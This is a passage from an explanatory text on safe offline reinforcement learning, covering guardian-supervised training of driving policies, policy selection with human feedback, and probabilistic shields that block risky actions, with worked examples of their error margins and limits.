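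The experimental results were much better than this. Collisions during training were close to zero, whereas the two algorithms mentioned earlier that had no guardian had hundreds. On new maps without the guardian, the trained policy completed 85% of its drives, with 0.56 collisions per drive. The guardian completed 86%, with 1.26 collisions per drive. This is one of the few comparisons between a learner and its teacher, though the teacher was another policy. The learner still hit something about once every two drives, so matching this teacher would not be enough for a real road.

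The protection depends on how good the guardian is. The learner had more collisions in training and earned lower returns with guardians that completed only 60% or 30% of their own drives. A simple rule that took over whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the road edge also worked badly, and the resulting policy completed 57% of its drives.

A human guardian doesn't meet the theorem's assumption in every state. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 20 metres in the second and a half that a person might need to notice a problem and take over. If the learner has already pulled out in front of a lorry, even an excellent driver may have no safe action left. People also don't compare each action with a fixed probability threshold. The trial with a human guardian, which still had about six collisions, is therefore evidence about that person and that simulator, not an application of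 the theorem.

A supervisor can also help to choose between several updated policies. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, score each policy by its reward minus a penalty for disagreeing with the human expert. They repeatedly run the policy with the highest value of

average score + β/√(number of trials),

where β sets the size of the bonus for policies with few trials. In their robot locomotion and traffic-light tasks, about 100 trials were enough to find the best policy. This rule is suitable for exploring under close supervision, but a company shouldn't use it to decide which policy to release, because the less it knows about a policy, the larger the bonus. For a release decision, it should subtract an allowance for uncertainty instead.

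### A shield that blocks actions

A *shield* removes dangerous actions from the policy's choices before it acts. Shields usually require a known model of the risks. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from recorded data:

1. For each action in each state, estimate the probability of every possible next state, with a margin of error.
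2. Find the highest probability within those margins that the action leads to an unsafe state before the goal, assuming the safest choices afterwards.
3. Block the action if this probability is θ or more, where θ is a limit that the engineers choose.
4. Run SPIBB on the remaining actions.

The margins come from dividing an error allowance, as with the 50 updates. With 800 possible transitions and a total allowance of 10%, each transition gets 0.0125%. The margin after N records is then √(9.68/(2N)), or 7 percentage points for 1,000 records. So an action that could cause a crash but never did in 1,000 records might still have a crash risk of about 7%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 48,000 records.

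The method corrects a weakness of SPIBB by not assuming that the demonstrators were safe. Where records are scarce, SPIBB keeps to the demonstrators' usual actions, but the shield tends to block them because its margins are wide there. It might also block a useful emergency swerve that drivers rarely make. The engineers have to know in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and every state must have at least one action that meets the limit. In states without such an action, the practical version permits the action closest to the limit and others nearly as good, so the guarantee no longer holds there.

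Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee limits the chance of an accident to θ only from the current state onwards, and only if the policy makes the safest choices from then on. It doesn't count risks already taken, so the policy's overall chance of an accident can exceed θ. Suppose θ is just above 1%, and at each of 100 junctions a car can either wait safely or take a gap with a 1% chance of a crash. The shield allows the gap every time, because the car could wait at all later junctions. A policy that takes all 100 gaps has a 63% chance of crashing.

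Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four small problems, with 1,000 repetitions each. With little data, shielded policies generally did better than unshielded ones, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. The other three problems had 26 to 64 states.

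A shield helps when the policy keeps changing because its guarantee covers all the permitted actions at once. Every later policy that obeys the shield shares the same error allowance, so 50 updates have a single 10% chance of relying on a faulty shield, instead of 50 separate chances. This holds only while the world matches the original records and the engineers don't change the shield. If they rebuild it from new data after each update, every rebuilt shield needs its own share of the allowance.
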